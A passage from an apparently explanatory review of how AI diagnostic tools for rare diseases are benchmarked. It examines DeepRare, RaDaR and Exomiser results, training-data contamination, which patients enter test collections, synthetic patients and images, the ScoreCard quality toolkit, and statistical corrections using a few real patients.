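| HMS | Outpatient clinic in Hannover | 88 | 39 | 57% |
| DDD | Database of gene-disease links | 2,283 | 2,150 | 43% |
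| MIMIC-IV-Rare | Hospital discharge summaries, Boston | 1,875 | 355 | 29% |
| Xinhua | Hospital records, Shanghai | 975 | 314 | 58% |
| Hunan | Hospital records, Hunan | 162 | 106 | 33% |

The team's main result, an average recall@1 of 57.18%, gives each dataset in the first seven rows equal weight, so one MME patient has as much influence as 47 Boston records. If every case counted equally, the average would be about 44%, and DeepRare's lead over the best competing system would shrink from 24 points to about 15, which is still large. A hospital may see a result below 57%, especially if its notes resemble the Boston summaries, where the right disease came first 29% of the time.

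The DDD row needs the most care. Its records came from Gene2Phenotype, a database in which curators list the genes that cause particular diseases. The 2,283 records describe 2,150 diseases, or about one each, so most of them look more like catalogue descriptions of a disease than like patients. These records make up 42% of the cases behind the average and account for about two thirds or more of the diseases that DeepRare "covers".

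The DeepRare team also tested five versions of the system, each built on a different language model. The 78% they report in the text for the 40 MME patients came from the version built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The version behind the 57% average scored 70% on the same patients. The difference is only three patients, but quoting the best version for one dataset and another version for the average makes the system look slightly better than any single version is.

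The team's other main comparison is with Exomiser, a widely used program that ranks a patient's gene variants by how damaging they look and how well the gene fits the phenotype terms. Among 168 Xinhua patients with sequenced exomes (the protein-coding part of the genome), DeepRare put the right disease first for 116 (69.1%) and Exomiser for 94 (55.9%). Among the 162 patients in Hunan, DeepRare did so for 103 (63.6%) and Exomiser for 94 (58.0%).

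DeepRare runs Exomiser as one of its steps and then reinterprets the output, so these figures measure what a language model adds to Exomiser. In Shanghai it corrected at least 22 of Exomiser's errors. The Hunan result is less certain because the published totals fit two different cases. DeepRare may have been right about nine patients that Exomiser missed and never wrong where Exomiser was right, which is unlikely to be luck. Or the split may have been 20 to 11, and a gap that large would occur by luck about 15% of the time. All 330 patients had a genetically confirmed diagnosis, so the comparison cannot show how either program behaves when the exome holds no answer, including whether it would confidently name a harmless variant.

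### Diseases with a single test case

The DeepRare team wanted to show that the system's skill extends beyond well-represented diseases to the rarest ones. Among diseases with ten or fewer test cases, DeepRare achieved a recall@1 above 0.8 for 31.8%, compared with 26.6% for the language model DeepSeek-R1 and 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3. The team describes this as "a high level of diagnostic accuracy" for those diseases.

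Many of these diseases have only one test case. In the DDD data, at least 2,017 of the 2,150 diseases have a single record, since there are only 133 more records than diseases. Allowing for overlap with the other datasets, more than half of the benchmark's diseases have one case. Recall@1 for a disease with one case can only be 0 or 1, so a single correct answer puts it above 0.8.

The table shows how often a tool would pass the test for a given disease if it were right 40% of the time on every disease, and if it were right 90% of the time.

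| Test cases for the disease | Correct answers needed | Tool with 40% recall | Tool with 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 90% |
| 2 | 2 | 16% | 81% |
| 3 | 3 | 6% | 73% |
| 5 | 5 | 1% | 59% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.2% | 74% |

Suppose three quarters of the diseases have one case, 15% have two and the rest have three or more. A tool with a 40% chance of being right on each case, whatever the disease, would then get every case right for about 33% of the diseases, although it is reliable on none of them. DeepRare's 31.8% is consistent with such a tool, but also with one that always recognises a third of the diseases and never recognises the others. The data cannot distinguish the two when most diseases have only one case.

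Two results for Baichuan-M1, a medical language model used for comparison, are also hard to reconcile. It passed the test for only 2.5% of the diseases, yet it was right on 29% of the DDD records, nearly all of which are the only record for their disease in DDD.

A sounder way to test the rarest diseases is to group them by prevalence and count correct answers across each group. The RaDaR team did this with RareArena cases they had held back from training, using at most three per disease so that a few well-reported diseases could not dominate. On the screening task, RaDaR beat the next-best model by 6.9 points for diseases that affect about one person in a million, and by 1.1 points for those that affect 1 to 5 in 10,000. This supports a claim about ultra-rare diseases as a group, but does not show which of them RaDaR can recognise.

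### Full hospital records against phenotype terms

RaDaR is a compact language model that a hospital can run on its own computers. Its developers trained it on published case reports and synthetic cases, then tested it on private admission notes from four hospitals that had supplied no training data. All the patients had a confirmed rare disease. Clinical experts extracted the diagnosis from each record, and the researchers cut the record just before the diagnosis first appeared. They measured recall@5, which is how often the correct diagnosis was among the model's top five suggestions.

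RaDaR's list contained the right disease for 67% of patients at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, 73% at Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing, 84% at Xijing Hospital in Xi'an and 48% at KK Women's and Children's Hospital in Singapore. At Peking Union, the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b both scored 62%. Scores therefore varied far more by hospital than by model, with a 36-point gap between Xi'an and Singapore and only a five-point gap among the three models at Peking Union.

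The RaDaR team also ran DeepRare at three of the hospitals and repeated RaDaR's test with phenotype terms instead of the full notes.

| Hospital | RaDaR, full notes | RaDaR, phenotype terms only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 67% | 35% | 32% |
| Xuanwu | 73% | 29% | 37% |
| Xijing | 84% | 56% | 63% |

DeepRare trailed RaDaR by 35, 35 and 21 points. The system differed slightly from the one the Shanghai team had tested, because one of its diagnostic programs was offline in May 2026 and its case bank contained only RareArena cases, the only ones its developers had released. A rival team also had less reason to tune it. But the middle column suggests that most of the gap comes from the input. When RaDaR had to work from phenotype terms, its score fell by 28 to 44 points and it did worse than DeepRare at two of the three hospitals.

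Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found an even larger drop when they tested their model, RareSeek-R1, on 4,306 records from the institutions that had supplied its training data (*A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*). The model put the right disease first in 68.4% of cases when given the full text and in 19.2% when given only phenotype terms. On the same records, Exomiser was right in 5.7% of cases using terms that software had extracted.

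Exomiser's score depends heavily on who picks the terms, so this result does not make it a bad program. Yang and colleagues also ran it on a reduced list that kept only the terms in the standard description of the patient's confirmed disease. Among patients with more than four such terms, its recall@5 rose from 13% to 43%. Making that selection requires knowing the diagnosis. The curators who turn a published report into phenotype terms do know it, and they probably choose the telling signs and leave out the rest. This may partly explain why Exomiser did much better on RareBench, a public collection of curated phenotype lists. It ranked the right disease first in 23% of cases there, and its recall@10 of 57.5% nearly matched RareSeek-R1's 57.7%.

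Full notes have the opposite weakness, because they can reveal too much. According to Yang and colleagues, phenotype terms leave out useful information, including genetic findings, treatment response and the results of earlier investigations. If a note records a mutation, or a drug given for only one disease, the doctors had already reached the diagnosis or were close to it. In a separate study of when doctors first suspected a disease, the RaDaR team dealt with this problem by counting an order for a highly specific test as suspicion. In the four-hospital test, they cut the notes only at the first explicit mention of the diagnosis, so such a test could remain in the text. Some of the advantage of full notes therefore comes from real clinical information and some probably from the doctors' own conclusions, but neither study separates the two.

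Eiz AlDin and colleagues sampled 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a research archive of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A language model found mentions of rare diseases in the notes of 223 patients, and four medical students checked each mention. At least three students agreed for 145 patients, who had 120 different diseases. Five openly available language models then received each patient's phenotype terms, and each named ten diseases per patient. The best model, Meta's Llama 3.3, included the right disease for 51 patients (35%) and put it first for 19%.

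These patients had an average of 128 phenotype terms each, compared with 4 to 19 in the datasets used to test DeepRare. Most of the 128 probably had nothing to do with the rare disease, since a person in hospital for one illness has signs of several others. Any confirmed rare disease in the notes counted as a correct answer, whether or not it had brought the patient to hospital. This makes the benchmark hard, perhaps harder than practice, where a doctor would say which of the 128 findings were puzzling. The students' work avoids one flaw of the DeepRare version of these records, which relied on billing codes to find the rare diseases. More than half of Orphanet's diseases have no direct match among those codes.

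The models in these tests are also getting old. GPT-5 is the newest general model in the published comparisons, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones. In the study by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5 put the right disease first for 57.8% of the 283 patients from independent hospitals, compared with 71.9% for RareSeek-R1. In *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which draws on journal reports and MIMIC-IV records, GPT-5 put the right disease first in 57.1% of 8,567 cases using the information available at a first visit, and in 81.0% once laboratory and imaging results were added. The RareLens system, which combines the answers of many language models, scored 65.5% and 88.4%. A benchmark that was very hard for the models of 2024 may be much easier for those of late 2026, so the low scores on MIMIC-RD are better evidence of how difficult the records are than of the limits of current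 AI.

### Contamination

Language models are trained on huge amounts of public text, including many of the case reports that later serve as test questions. A model trained on a report may recall the diagnosis when tested on that case. This contamination inflates the score by an amount that cannot be measured without access to the training data. The RaDaR team acknowledge that they cannot rule it out, since their base model was trained on large public collections.

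Systems that search for information while they work can be contaminated even if the underlying model has never seen the test case. One of DeepRare's two routes to the answer is its case bank, which holds 49,685 cases from published literature. The DeepRare team removed identical matches between the bank and the test cases, but this would miss a patient who appears in both with differently worded signs. The bank may also hold a test patient's relatives, since one report often covers a brother and sister.

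The bank helped on some collections but not on others. GPT-4o alone ranked the right disease first for one of the 40 MME patients, and with the bank it did so for 25. On the RAMEDIS cases, the bank raised this rate from 35% to 70%, but for the patients from the Hannover clinic it stayed at 48%. The team attributes the difference to the bank holding very similar, though not identical, cases for MME and RAMEDIS. Some of the gain is legitimate, because a doctor who remembers a similar patient also does better. But the bank will seldom hold such a similar case for a patient with an ultra-rare disease.

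To check this, the team picked out 153 Xinhua patients whose diseases were absent from the bank. DeepRare ranked the right disease first for 37% of them, compared with 58% of all Xinhua patients. The underlying language model alone also scored lower on these patients, 26% compared with 42%, so they were harder to diagnose in any case. DeepRare still added 11 points to the model's score, compared with 16 points for the full set. The 37% figure is probably a better guide to its accuracy on the rarest diseases.

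The other route is the web, because DeepRare sends a patient's phenotype terms to a search engine such as Bing or Google and to medical databases such as PubMed, and reads the top results. In describing these tools, the team mentions no step that blocks the article a test case came from. A search for a dozen unusual signs could easily return that article, and its title would usually name the disease. This concern applies to the datasets from published papers but not to the unpublished records from Xinhua and Hunan, so the hospital results are more trustworthy.

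RareArena rephrased the published cases, which prevents a model from completing a memorised sentence. But the age, signs and test results are unchanged, and an unusual combination of them may be enough for a model to recognise the case. RaDaR used private hospital records, which are a stronger safeguard against memorisation, but other researchers cannot rerun the test without access to them.

A third approach relies on dates, because a model cannot have trained on a report that appeared after its training ended. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) divided 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* by whether they appeared before or after each model's cutoff date, then compared how often the model's list of diagnoses included the right one. A much lower rate on the newer cases would suggest that the model had memorised older ones. With only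 61 cases, the difference between the groups could be uncertain by as much as 25 percentage points either way, so the comparison could detect only severe contamination.

*LiveClin* (2026) extends the idea with two private sets of 140 questions, built from case reports published in July and August 2025, to compare with a public benchmark that models may eventually train on. A model that does well on the public questions and badly on the private ones has probably seen the public ones. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were right about a quarter of the time, and at that accuracy chance alone could move a score on 140 questions by about seven points in either direction.

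Date-based tests are least useful for ultra-rare diseases, which need them most, because doctors publish so few new cases. If doctors had published the 34 or so cases of a typical journal-only disease steadily over 20 years, a six-month window would contain about one. Benchmarks of fresh cases therefore consist mainly of better-known rare diseases, and the ultra-rare ones remain in older collections that may be contaminated.

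Models can score poorly even on cases whose diagnoses are public. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 176 cases from a fan website about the television series *House M.D.*, which gives the diagnoses. The models were right in 16% to 39% of cases. This is weak evidence about medicine because the patients are fictional, each model wrote its own summary of every episode before diagnosing it, and a program scored the answers by comparing text strings. The study also did not check for memorisation, so it is unclear whether the best model's 39% came from reasoning or recall.

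### Which patients enter a collection

Even an uncontaminated benchmark contains only patients whom someone was able to diagnose or chose to write about. It is unclear whether this makes the cases easier or harder than those doctors usually see. The DeepRare paper regards published cases as relatively easy because they tend to be typical and well documented, while *LiveClin* observes that many reports concentrate on what was atypical about a patient. Both can be true, since doctors reporting a newly discovered disease have to present a clear and complete picture to convince a journal, but once the disease is familiar, journals mostly publish unusual cases.

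Search methods also affect which cases a collection includes. *RareAlert* (2026), a screening tool, gathered 268,087 cases by searching PubMed for every Orphanet disease. If a search returned more than 100 articles, only the 100 that PubMed ranked as most relevant were kept. Reports that centre on one disease and name it prominently are likely to rank highest. Reports in which the diagnosis emerged late, or alongside another illness, may be left out, although these are the diagnoses where doctors most need help.

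Some scores also depend on the mix of patients. In *RareLens*, 27% of the 157,525 cases are rare diseases, and on its test set the system's screening tool had a sensitivity of 77.8%, a specificity of 93.5% and a positive predictive value of 82%. If 5% of the people who see a doctor have a rare disease, which is near the upper end of the usual population estimates, the same sensitivity and specificity give a positive predictive value of about 39%.

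Hospital collections don't depend on what journals choose to publish, but they are selective in other ways. All four hospitals in the RaDaR test are specialist centres, to which other doctors had already referred many of the patients, and the test included only people with a confirmed diagnosis. Undiagnosed patients are the people such software is meant to help, but every benchmark described here leaves them out because there is no known answer to score against. They probably have fewer of the textbook signs than diagnosed patients, and if so, a tool will do worse on them than on any collection of solved cases.

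## Tests on synthetic patients and images

For many of the rarest diseases, even the largest benchmarks have one test case or none, so some developers create synthetic cases. These are patient records or images that come from rules or a generative model instead of from real people. A program can produce thousands of them in an hour.

Developers use synthetic cases both to train tools and to test them, but flawed cases do more damage in testing. Harm from flawed training cases will show up when developers test the tool on real patients, whereas flaws in synthetic test cases distort the score and nothing later corrects it.

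Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025) measured this difference with intensive care records in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*. They used the c statistic, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. When they trained a model to predict deaths using synthetic records from a generator called TimeDiff, its c statistic on real patients differed by 0.003 from that of a model trained on real records. When they trained on real records and tested on synthetic ones, the c statistic was off by 0.019, about six times as much. They attribute the larger error to generators smoothing the data, which keeps common patterns but averages out unusual ones. A model can adapt to smoothed data only during training. This problem especially affects tests for rare diseases because they depend on unusual patterns.

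### How developers make synthetic patients

The simplest method is to sample signs from a knowledge base. Curators of the Human Phenotype Ontology list the signs of each disease and, for many diseases, how often each sign occurs. For Blau syndrome, an inherited inflammatory disease, they list swollen joints as very frequent (80% to 99% of patients), glaucoma as frequent (30% to 79%) and facial palsy as occasional (5% to 29%). To simulate a patient, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each sign and includes the sign if the number is below its frequency. If the program uses frequencies of 90%, 55% and 17% for these signs, about 41 in 100 simulated patients would have swollen joints and glaucoma without facial palsy, and about 8 would have all three signs.

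*Phen-Gen* (2015) extended the method to genetics by adding a known disease-causing mutation to the genome of a healthy person. The records of such simulated patients are unrealistically clean, because real doctors miss signs, describe them vaguely and record unrelated ones. To imitate this, the program in *Simulation of undiagnosed patients with novel genetic conditions* (Alsentzer, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) deletes many of the signs, replaces some of the others with vaguer terms ("long fingers" for "arachnodactyly") and adds common complaints of people the same age, taken from insurance claims. It also gives each patient a list of about 14 plausible candidate genes, only one of which causes the disease.

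Chen and colleagues, the RaDaR team, also had GPT-4o turn the sampled signs into a written case. In the first round, they withheld the disease's name so that the model would not fall back on a textbook description. In the second, they supplied the name and asked the model to correct anything implausible.

Sampling of this kind usually treats signs as independent. Nishibayashi, Kanazawa and Yamada (2025), in *Evaluating Rare Disease Diagnostic Performance in Symptom Checkers*, point out that the ontology does not record that swelling is more likely in patients with kidney failure. If half the patients with some disease had both signs and the other half had neither, independent sampling would give a quarter of the simulated patients kidney failure without swelling and another quarter swelling without kidney failure, although no real patient with the disease would have either pattern.

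Another method, used by the open-source program Synthea, simulates an imaginary person's whole medical history from birth to the present. For each disease, medical experts write a module, a sequence of events such as a first symptom, a clinic visit, a test result and a prescription, each with its own probabilities. A simple module for cystic fibrosis could draw the time of diagnosis from an exponential distribution, since screening finds most patients as newborns and a few are diagnosed later. It could then draw the sweat test result, a chloride level, from between 60 and 80 millimoles per litre.

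Truong and Röttger (2026), in *SYNRARE*, built a graphical interface for Synthea that makes a "rare disease" by altering the module for a common one. In their example, the user opens the bronchitis module and sets how much to widen the spread of the values, how far to shift their range, and the probability that any given event changes. With a range shift of 2, a value that normally falls between 25 and 50 could move to between 50 and 75. They used a shift of 1.2, and the result overlapped heavily with ordinary bronchitis.

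Truong and Röttger present the altered bronchitis as an artificial condition and intend the data for testing whether an algorithm can separate a small group of patients from a large, similar one. They also warn that Synthea produces "idealized" histories, whereas real records have gaps and misleading entries. A developer could use SYNRARE to learn how different a rare group must be before a search program finds it, but not to estimate how many patients with Fabry disease the program would find in a hospital.

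Generative models can also make images. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that developers have added to real images. It then makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps, guided by a text description. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) further trained Stable Diffusion 2.1, a general image generator, on 62,829 slices from the chest CT scans of 644 people. Their text descriptions gave the person's age and sex and whether the scan showed covid-19. This approach needs far more real data than the others. A developer with 40 patients would have to train the generator on people who could otherwise have been in the test set.

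### Synthetic cases as training material

The RaDaR team trained their full model on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones. To measure what the synthetic cases contributed, they trained smaller versions of the model on real cases, synthetic cases, or both, and tested each on real cases. The version trained only on real cases was right 37.6% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the one trained only on synthetic cases. Training on both also gave better results than training on real cases alone.

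The gain was largest, at 7.3 points, for diseases with no real training case. Many diseases had none because the team set aside up to three cases of each for testing, which left nothing to train on if three or fewer had been published. Real training cases covered only 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and adding synthetic cases raised this to 33%. More synthetic cases per disease also helped, but slowly. Based on the trend in the RareArena collection, doubling the number of synthetic cases would raise accuracy from 37% to about 39%.

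These results are good evidence that synthetic cases are useful for training, because the test patients were real, but it is less clear where the useful information came from. GPT-4o wrote the synthetic cases, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning that RaDaR learned to imitate. Both models were trained on a large amount of medical text, possibly including some of the test reports. Part of the gain could therefore come from information about the diseases in their training data, and the rest from the lists in Orphanet.

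### Synthetic patients as a test

Nishibayashi and his co-authors at Ubie tested whether synthetic patients can predict how a change to a tool will affect real users. Ubie's symptom checker asks people questions and suggests possible causes. For eight past updates, each aimed at one disease, the team ran the old and new versions on 100 synthetic patients per disease, then compared the predicted change in recall@8 with the change measured on reports from real users.

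| Disease | Sign frequencies available | Predicted change (points) | Actual change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behçet's disease | Yes | 0 | +5 |
| Neuromyelitis optica | Yes | −20 | −40 |
| Scleroderma | Yes | +33 | +15 |
| Myasthenia gravis | Yes | −7 | −12 |
| Lupus | Yes | −26 | −37 |
| Multiple sclerosis | No | −6 | +19 |
| Crohn's disease | No | +32 | +2 |
| Parkinson's disease | No | +56 | +46 |

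For the five diseases with sign frequencies, the predictions tracked the actual changes well (R² was 0.83, where 1 is a perfect linear fit), although some were wrong by a factor of two. For the other three, the researchers had to assume that every sign occurs in half of patients, and the prediction for multiple sclerosis was in the wrong direction. Five diseases is a small sample, and the study could include only diseases with more than 30 user reports. Two of them, Parkinson's and Crohn's, are not rare. For ultra-rare diseases, sign frequencies are often missing or come from a handful of patients, so predictions would probably be worse.

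Nishibayashi and colleagues also say that their method cannot predict the recall itself, because real users describe their illnesses differently from the ontology. Many people with jaundice, for example, do not notice it. The synthetic patients may therefore be good enough for detecting that an update has damaged the tool, but not for estimating how often the tool is right.

Alsentzer and her team tested whether simulated patients are as hard to diagnose as real ones. They simulated 20 patients for each of 2,134 disorders and compared them with patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people other doctors could not diagnose. Nine algorithms ranked each patient's candidate genes and performed similarly on real and simulated patients, except in the easiest category, where both the disease and its gene were already known.

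A separate program classified patients as simulated or real with 94.9% accuracy, but this may be weak evidence that the two groups differ. The comparison group had 20 simulated patients for every real one, so if the program was tested on that mix, it could have scored 95% by calling everyone simulated. A more practical concern is that 85% of the simulated patients had a known disease with a known gene, compared with 58% of the real ones. An average over all the simulated patients would therefore overstate the algorithms' performance, and Alsentzer and colleagues recommend reporting each category separately.

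The CT study is the most direct test on images. The researchers trained a classifier on real scans to detect covid-19, then scored it on 16,761 real slices and the same number of synthetic ones. The c statistic was 0.9996 on the real slices and 0.9985 on the synthetic ones. Sensitivity was 99.4% on the real slices and 98.5% on the synthetic ones, and positive predictive value was 99.0% and 96.4%. Testing only on the synthetic slices would have slightly underestimated the performance of a very good classifier.

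The researchers then asked whether synthetic images could measure performance in small subgroups, such as women under 20. They treated the results on 71,037 real slices as the truth and compared them with two estimates, one from the 16,761 real slices and one from 71,037 synthetic slices. They measured the error in the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every answer is right and about 0 for guesswork.

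| Real slices available for the subgroup | Average error, small real test | Average error, synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,500 | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| 1,500 or more | 0.070 | 0.178 |

The synthetic test was better when real slices were scarce but worse when they were plentiful. The threshold of 1,500 slices is only about 17 people, since the small test had about 90 slices per person. A developer with 40 patients would be above it, although slices from one person are much alike and the researchers say the threshold will differ for other generators.

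Two features of the study probably favour the synthetic images. The generator had trained on most of the patients whose scans later served as the ground truth. It had also trained on 644 people, far more than any ultra-rare disease can supply. The synthetic subgroups also may not have been the intended ones. A separate program that estimated age from the synthetic images put them in the intended age group only 33% to 37% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five groups.

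The earlier intensive-care study had a similar design. It divided patients into 32 subgroups by age, sex and ethnicity, and compared a small real test set with a large synthetic one in each. Synthetic data from the best generator cut the average error in the c statistic by 33% to 43%, depending on the task, and gave a better estimate than the real set in 72% to 84% of the subgroups. But the study had a similar weakness, because the patients used to establish the true c statistic came from the generator's own training data. Over all patients, an older generator called HealthGen misjudged the c statistic by 0.13 to 0.19, enough to make a useful model look worthless, while the best one was off by 0.003 to 0.014.

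*A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) describes ChexGen, which generates synthetic chest X-rays. When used as test images, these X-rays showed much the same differences between demographic groups as real images did. The researchers generated them from the text of real radiology reports, so they too relied on a large supply of real patients.

### Measuring the quality of synthetic images

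Developers need a way to evaluate synthetic images before using them. The usual measures compare the overall statistics of synthetic and real images, and an image can score well on these while showing an anatomically impossible organ. In November 2026, FDA scientists released ScoreCard, a free toolkit that checks more than how closely synthetic images resemble real ones. *Beyond Fidelity* (Kahaki, Webber and colleagues, 2026) describes the seven dimensions it is based on.

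| Dimension | What it covers | How ScoreCard measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Congruence | Whether synthetic and real data have similar distributions | Distances between the distributions of image features |
| Coverage | Whether the synthetic data are as varied as the real data | Spread of the features and overlap with the real data |
| Constraint | Whether the images obey anatomy and geometry | Constraint violation rate |
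| Completeness | Whether the information needed for the task is present | Share of expected fields filled in |
| Consistency | Whether completeness holds across subgroups and over time | Variation between subgroups |
| Comprehension | Whether the documentation explains how the data came about | A checklist |
| Compliance | Whether the data meet regulations and institutional policies | Not measured; left to whoever supplies the data |

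The constraint violation rate is the share of synthetic samples that break at least one rule. For N samples and a list of rules:

CVR = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxₖ I(sᵢ, cₖ)

I(sᵢ, cₖ) is 1 if sample i breaks rule k and 0 otherwise. Taking the maximum over the rules counts each image once, however many rules it breaks. Suppose that among 160 synthetic tissue images, eight contain a cell of impossible shape and five have an impossible colour, including three with both faults. Ten images break at least one rule, so the rate is about 6%.

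The rate depends on who writes the rules. In the toolkit's standard version, a synthetic image breaks a rule if one of its features falls outside the range found in the real reference images. This is reasonable with a large reference set, but images from a dozen patients give a narrow range, and a realistic image of an unusual patient would count as a violation. A generator that only copied those images would score perfectly, so a developer has to read the rate together with coverage.

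Kahaki and colleagues demonstrated the toolkit on three kinds of image. A breast X-ray generator trained on images of Swedish women covered the range of real X-rays from US patients better than one trained on images of Vietnamese women (an overlap of 0.76 compared with 0.41, where 1 is complete). They also produced head scans of 1,000 simulated patients from a single detailed digital model of a head, varying the arteries and simulating the physics of the scanner. These scans covered only a small part of the variety in 1,800 real ones. The synthetic tissue slides resembled real ones fairly well, but 44% of their accompanying information was missing, compared with 12% for the real slides.

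The toolkit has no pass mark because the scientists think the right threshold depends on the kind of image and its use. They are still studying whether a good ScoreCard result predicts how well a diagnostic tool will perform. Until they finish, a developer can use the toolkit to reject bad synthetic data, but a good result gives little reason to trust a diagnostic tool's test score on that data. The paper does not set FDA policy on synthetic evidence.

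### The circularity objection

Synthetic patients contain only what their makers already knew. Suppose doctors have published three cases of a disease, all in patients who had seizures in infancy. A knowledge base will list infant seizures, every simulated patient will probably have them, and a tool that has learned the same list will recognise nearly all of them. If the disease also has a mild adult form without seizures that nobody has yet linked to it, the test cannot include any patients with that form, and the tool's score will mainly show that it has learned the list.

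Synthetic patients are an even weaker test when they come from the same source as the diagnostic tool. Exomiser uses the associations between diseases and signs in the Human Phenotype Ontology, and RaDaR was trained partly on cases built from Orphanet and the ontology. A developer who tested either tool on patients sampled from the same databases would be testing whether it could work back from signs to diseases using the associations that generated the patients. Generative image models have a similar problem, since they can only recombine what was in their training images.

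Making more synthetic patients does not help. The average squared error of a synthetic estimate has two parts:

error² = bias² + p(1 − p)/N

Testing on more synthetic patients reduces the sampling error in a tool's measured sensitivity, but not the bias, which is the difference between its sensitivity on synthetic patients and on real ones. If the true sensitivity is 70% and the synthetic patients are easier, so that the tool recognises 85% of them, a test on 10,000 synthetic patients will give a 95% interval of about 84% to 86%. A test on 20 real patients might find 14 correct, with an exact 95% interval of 46% to 88%. Only the second, much wider interval includes the true sensitivity.

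Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion more generally in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*. They prove that, in the limit of unlimited data, a model's true error is at least its error on synthetic data minus a term for how differently the model performs on similar real and synthetic cases. Only a better generator can shrink that term, and measuring it requires real cases.

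The formula also explains why synthetic images did better for small subgroups in the CT study. For a tool with 70% sensitivity, a test on five real patients is typically off by about 20 points, and a test on 40 by about 7. A synthetic test with a bias of 15 points would therefore be more accurate than a test on five real patients but less accurate than one on 40. But a developer with no real patients cannot know how large the bias is.

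### What simulation can still test

The objection is strongest against using a synthetic score to estimate real accuracy. Developers can also use synthetic patients to test robustness, or how much a tool's performance drops when its input gets worse. *A new method to measure the semantic similarity from query phenotypic abnormalities* simulated 1,100 patients with 44 syndromes, then made three altered copies of the set, one with irrelevant signs added, one with vaguer terms and one with both. Since the underlying patients are the same, any drop in performance comes from these changes.

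Alsentzer's team tested Phrank, a program that ranks genes, on simulated patients. The causal gene had an average rank of 1.9 in clean cases, 2.0 in cases with missing, vague and irrelevant signs, 2.6 in cases with misleading genes alone, and 2.9 in cases with both. A developer could reasonably conclude that Phrank's main weakness is misleading genes, although their effect could be larger or smaller in real patients.

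Developers can also use synthetic patients to check which diseases a tool covers. A tool that cannot recognise the textbook form of a disease is unlikely to recognise real patients, who are mostly harder to diagnose, so only a failure on synthetic patients is informative. A developer can run this check on thousands of diseases overnight, but not on every disease. The RaDaR team could make no synthetic cases for nearly 2,000 rare diseases, mostly ultra-rare ones, because the databases did not list their signs.

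Simulations can also deliberately include difficult patients, if someone knows what makes them difficult. To test tools on diseases that were new to the tools, Alsentzer's team restricted them to medical knowledge from 2015 and simulated patients with diseases and genes that researchers linked later. When both the disease and its gene were new, the best algorithm ranked the causal gene 6.0 on average among about 14 candidates, not much better than the 7.5 or so expected from a random order. This design avoids part of the circularity because the simulated patients are based on knowledge that the tools don't have. It still leaves out anything that was undiscovered when the patients were simulated.

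### Correcting a synthetic score with a few real patients

Prediction-powered inference uses a small real sample to measure the bias of an estimate based on synthetic labels, then subtracts that bias. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) contrasts this method with the mistake of treating synthetic and real labels as interchangeable.

Suppose a tool has suggested a diagnosis for each of 1,040 real patients. A panel of specialists has time to check only 40 of the suggestions, but a language model can judge all of them. The formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) amounts to this:

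estimate = λ × (average model verdict on the unchecked patients) + average over the checked patients of (panel verdict − λ × model verdict)

A verdict is 1 if the suggestion is right and 0 if it is wrong, and λ sets how much weight the model's verdicts get. Suppose λ = 1 and the model accepts 80% of the 1,000 unchecked suggestions. Of the 40 checked ones, the model accepts 30 (75%) and the panel accepts 28 (70%), all among the model's 30, so the model's acceptance rate is 5 points too high. The corrected estimate is 80% − 5% = 75%.

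This estimate has a standard error of about 3.7 points, compared with 7.2 points for the panel's 40 verdicts alone. The panel would have to check roughly 150 patients to match that without the model. But the gain depends on the model and the panel usually agreeing, and two disagreements are too few to measure the rate of agreement well. If they had disagreed on 12 of the 40, the correction would have added more noise than it removed, and the analyst should choose a smaller λ. At λ = 0 the formula uses only the panel's verdicts. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model's verdicts are often wrong.

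This method needs real patients throughout, and only the verdicts on them are synthetic. *PERRY* (2025), on a different kind of prediction problem, points out that wholly synthetic cases need another approach. This is because if a developer measures the bias of a synthetic test as the real score minus the synthetic score, then adds that bias to the synthetic score, the synthetic score cancels out. Only the score on the few real patients remains, with the same wide interval as before.

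Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, propose a way to use synthetic data alone when no real data exist for a question. They measure how wrong synthetic data were on similar past questions and widen the new interval accordingly. They tested the method on opinion surveys, using a language model to simulate respondents and 33 earlier survey questions to measure its errors. Intervals calculated as if the simulated respondents were real people were too narrow and missed the true averages, while the widened intervals contained the true averages about as often as intended.

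In diagnosis, the past questions would be diseases that have both real and synthetic patients. Suppose a developer has 39 such diseases and knows exactly how much the tool's real sensitivity differed from its synthetic sensitivity for each. Suppose also that, leaving out the highest and lowest differences, real sensitivity was between 25 points lower and 3 points higher than synthetic sensitivity. For a new disease with no real patients, a synthetic interval of 84% to 86% would then widen to 59% to 89%. If the new disease resembles the other 39, the wider interval will include the true sensitivity at least 85% of the time.

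The developer would not know the 39 differences exactly. With five real patients per disease, each measured difference would be largely due to chance, and allowing for this would make the final interval much wider. The method also assumes that the new disease is like a random draw from the same group as the others, which is a form of the assumption behind hierarchical models. Diseases with no real test patients tend to have the least detailed entries in the knowledge bases, so their synthetic patients are probably less realistic than those for the 39. Tan and Zrnic show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the new disease becomes less like the others, but a developer would need real patients with the new disease to measure how much it differs.

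## Pooling patients through registries and federated testing

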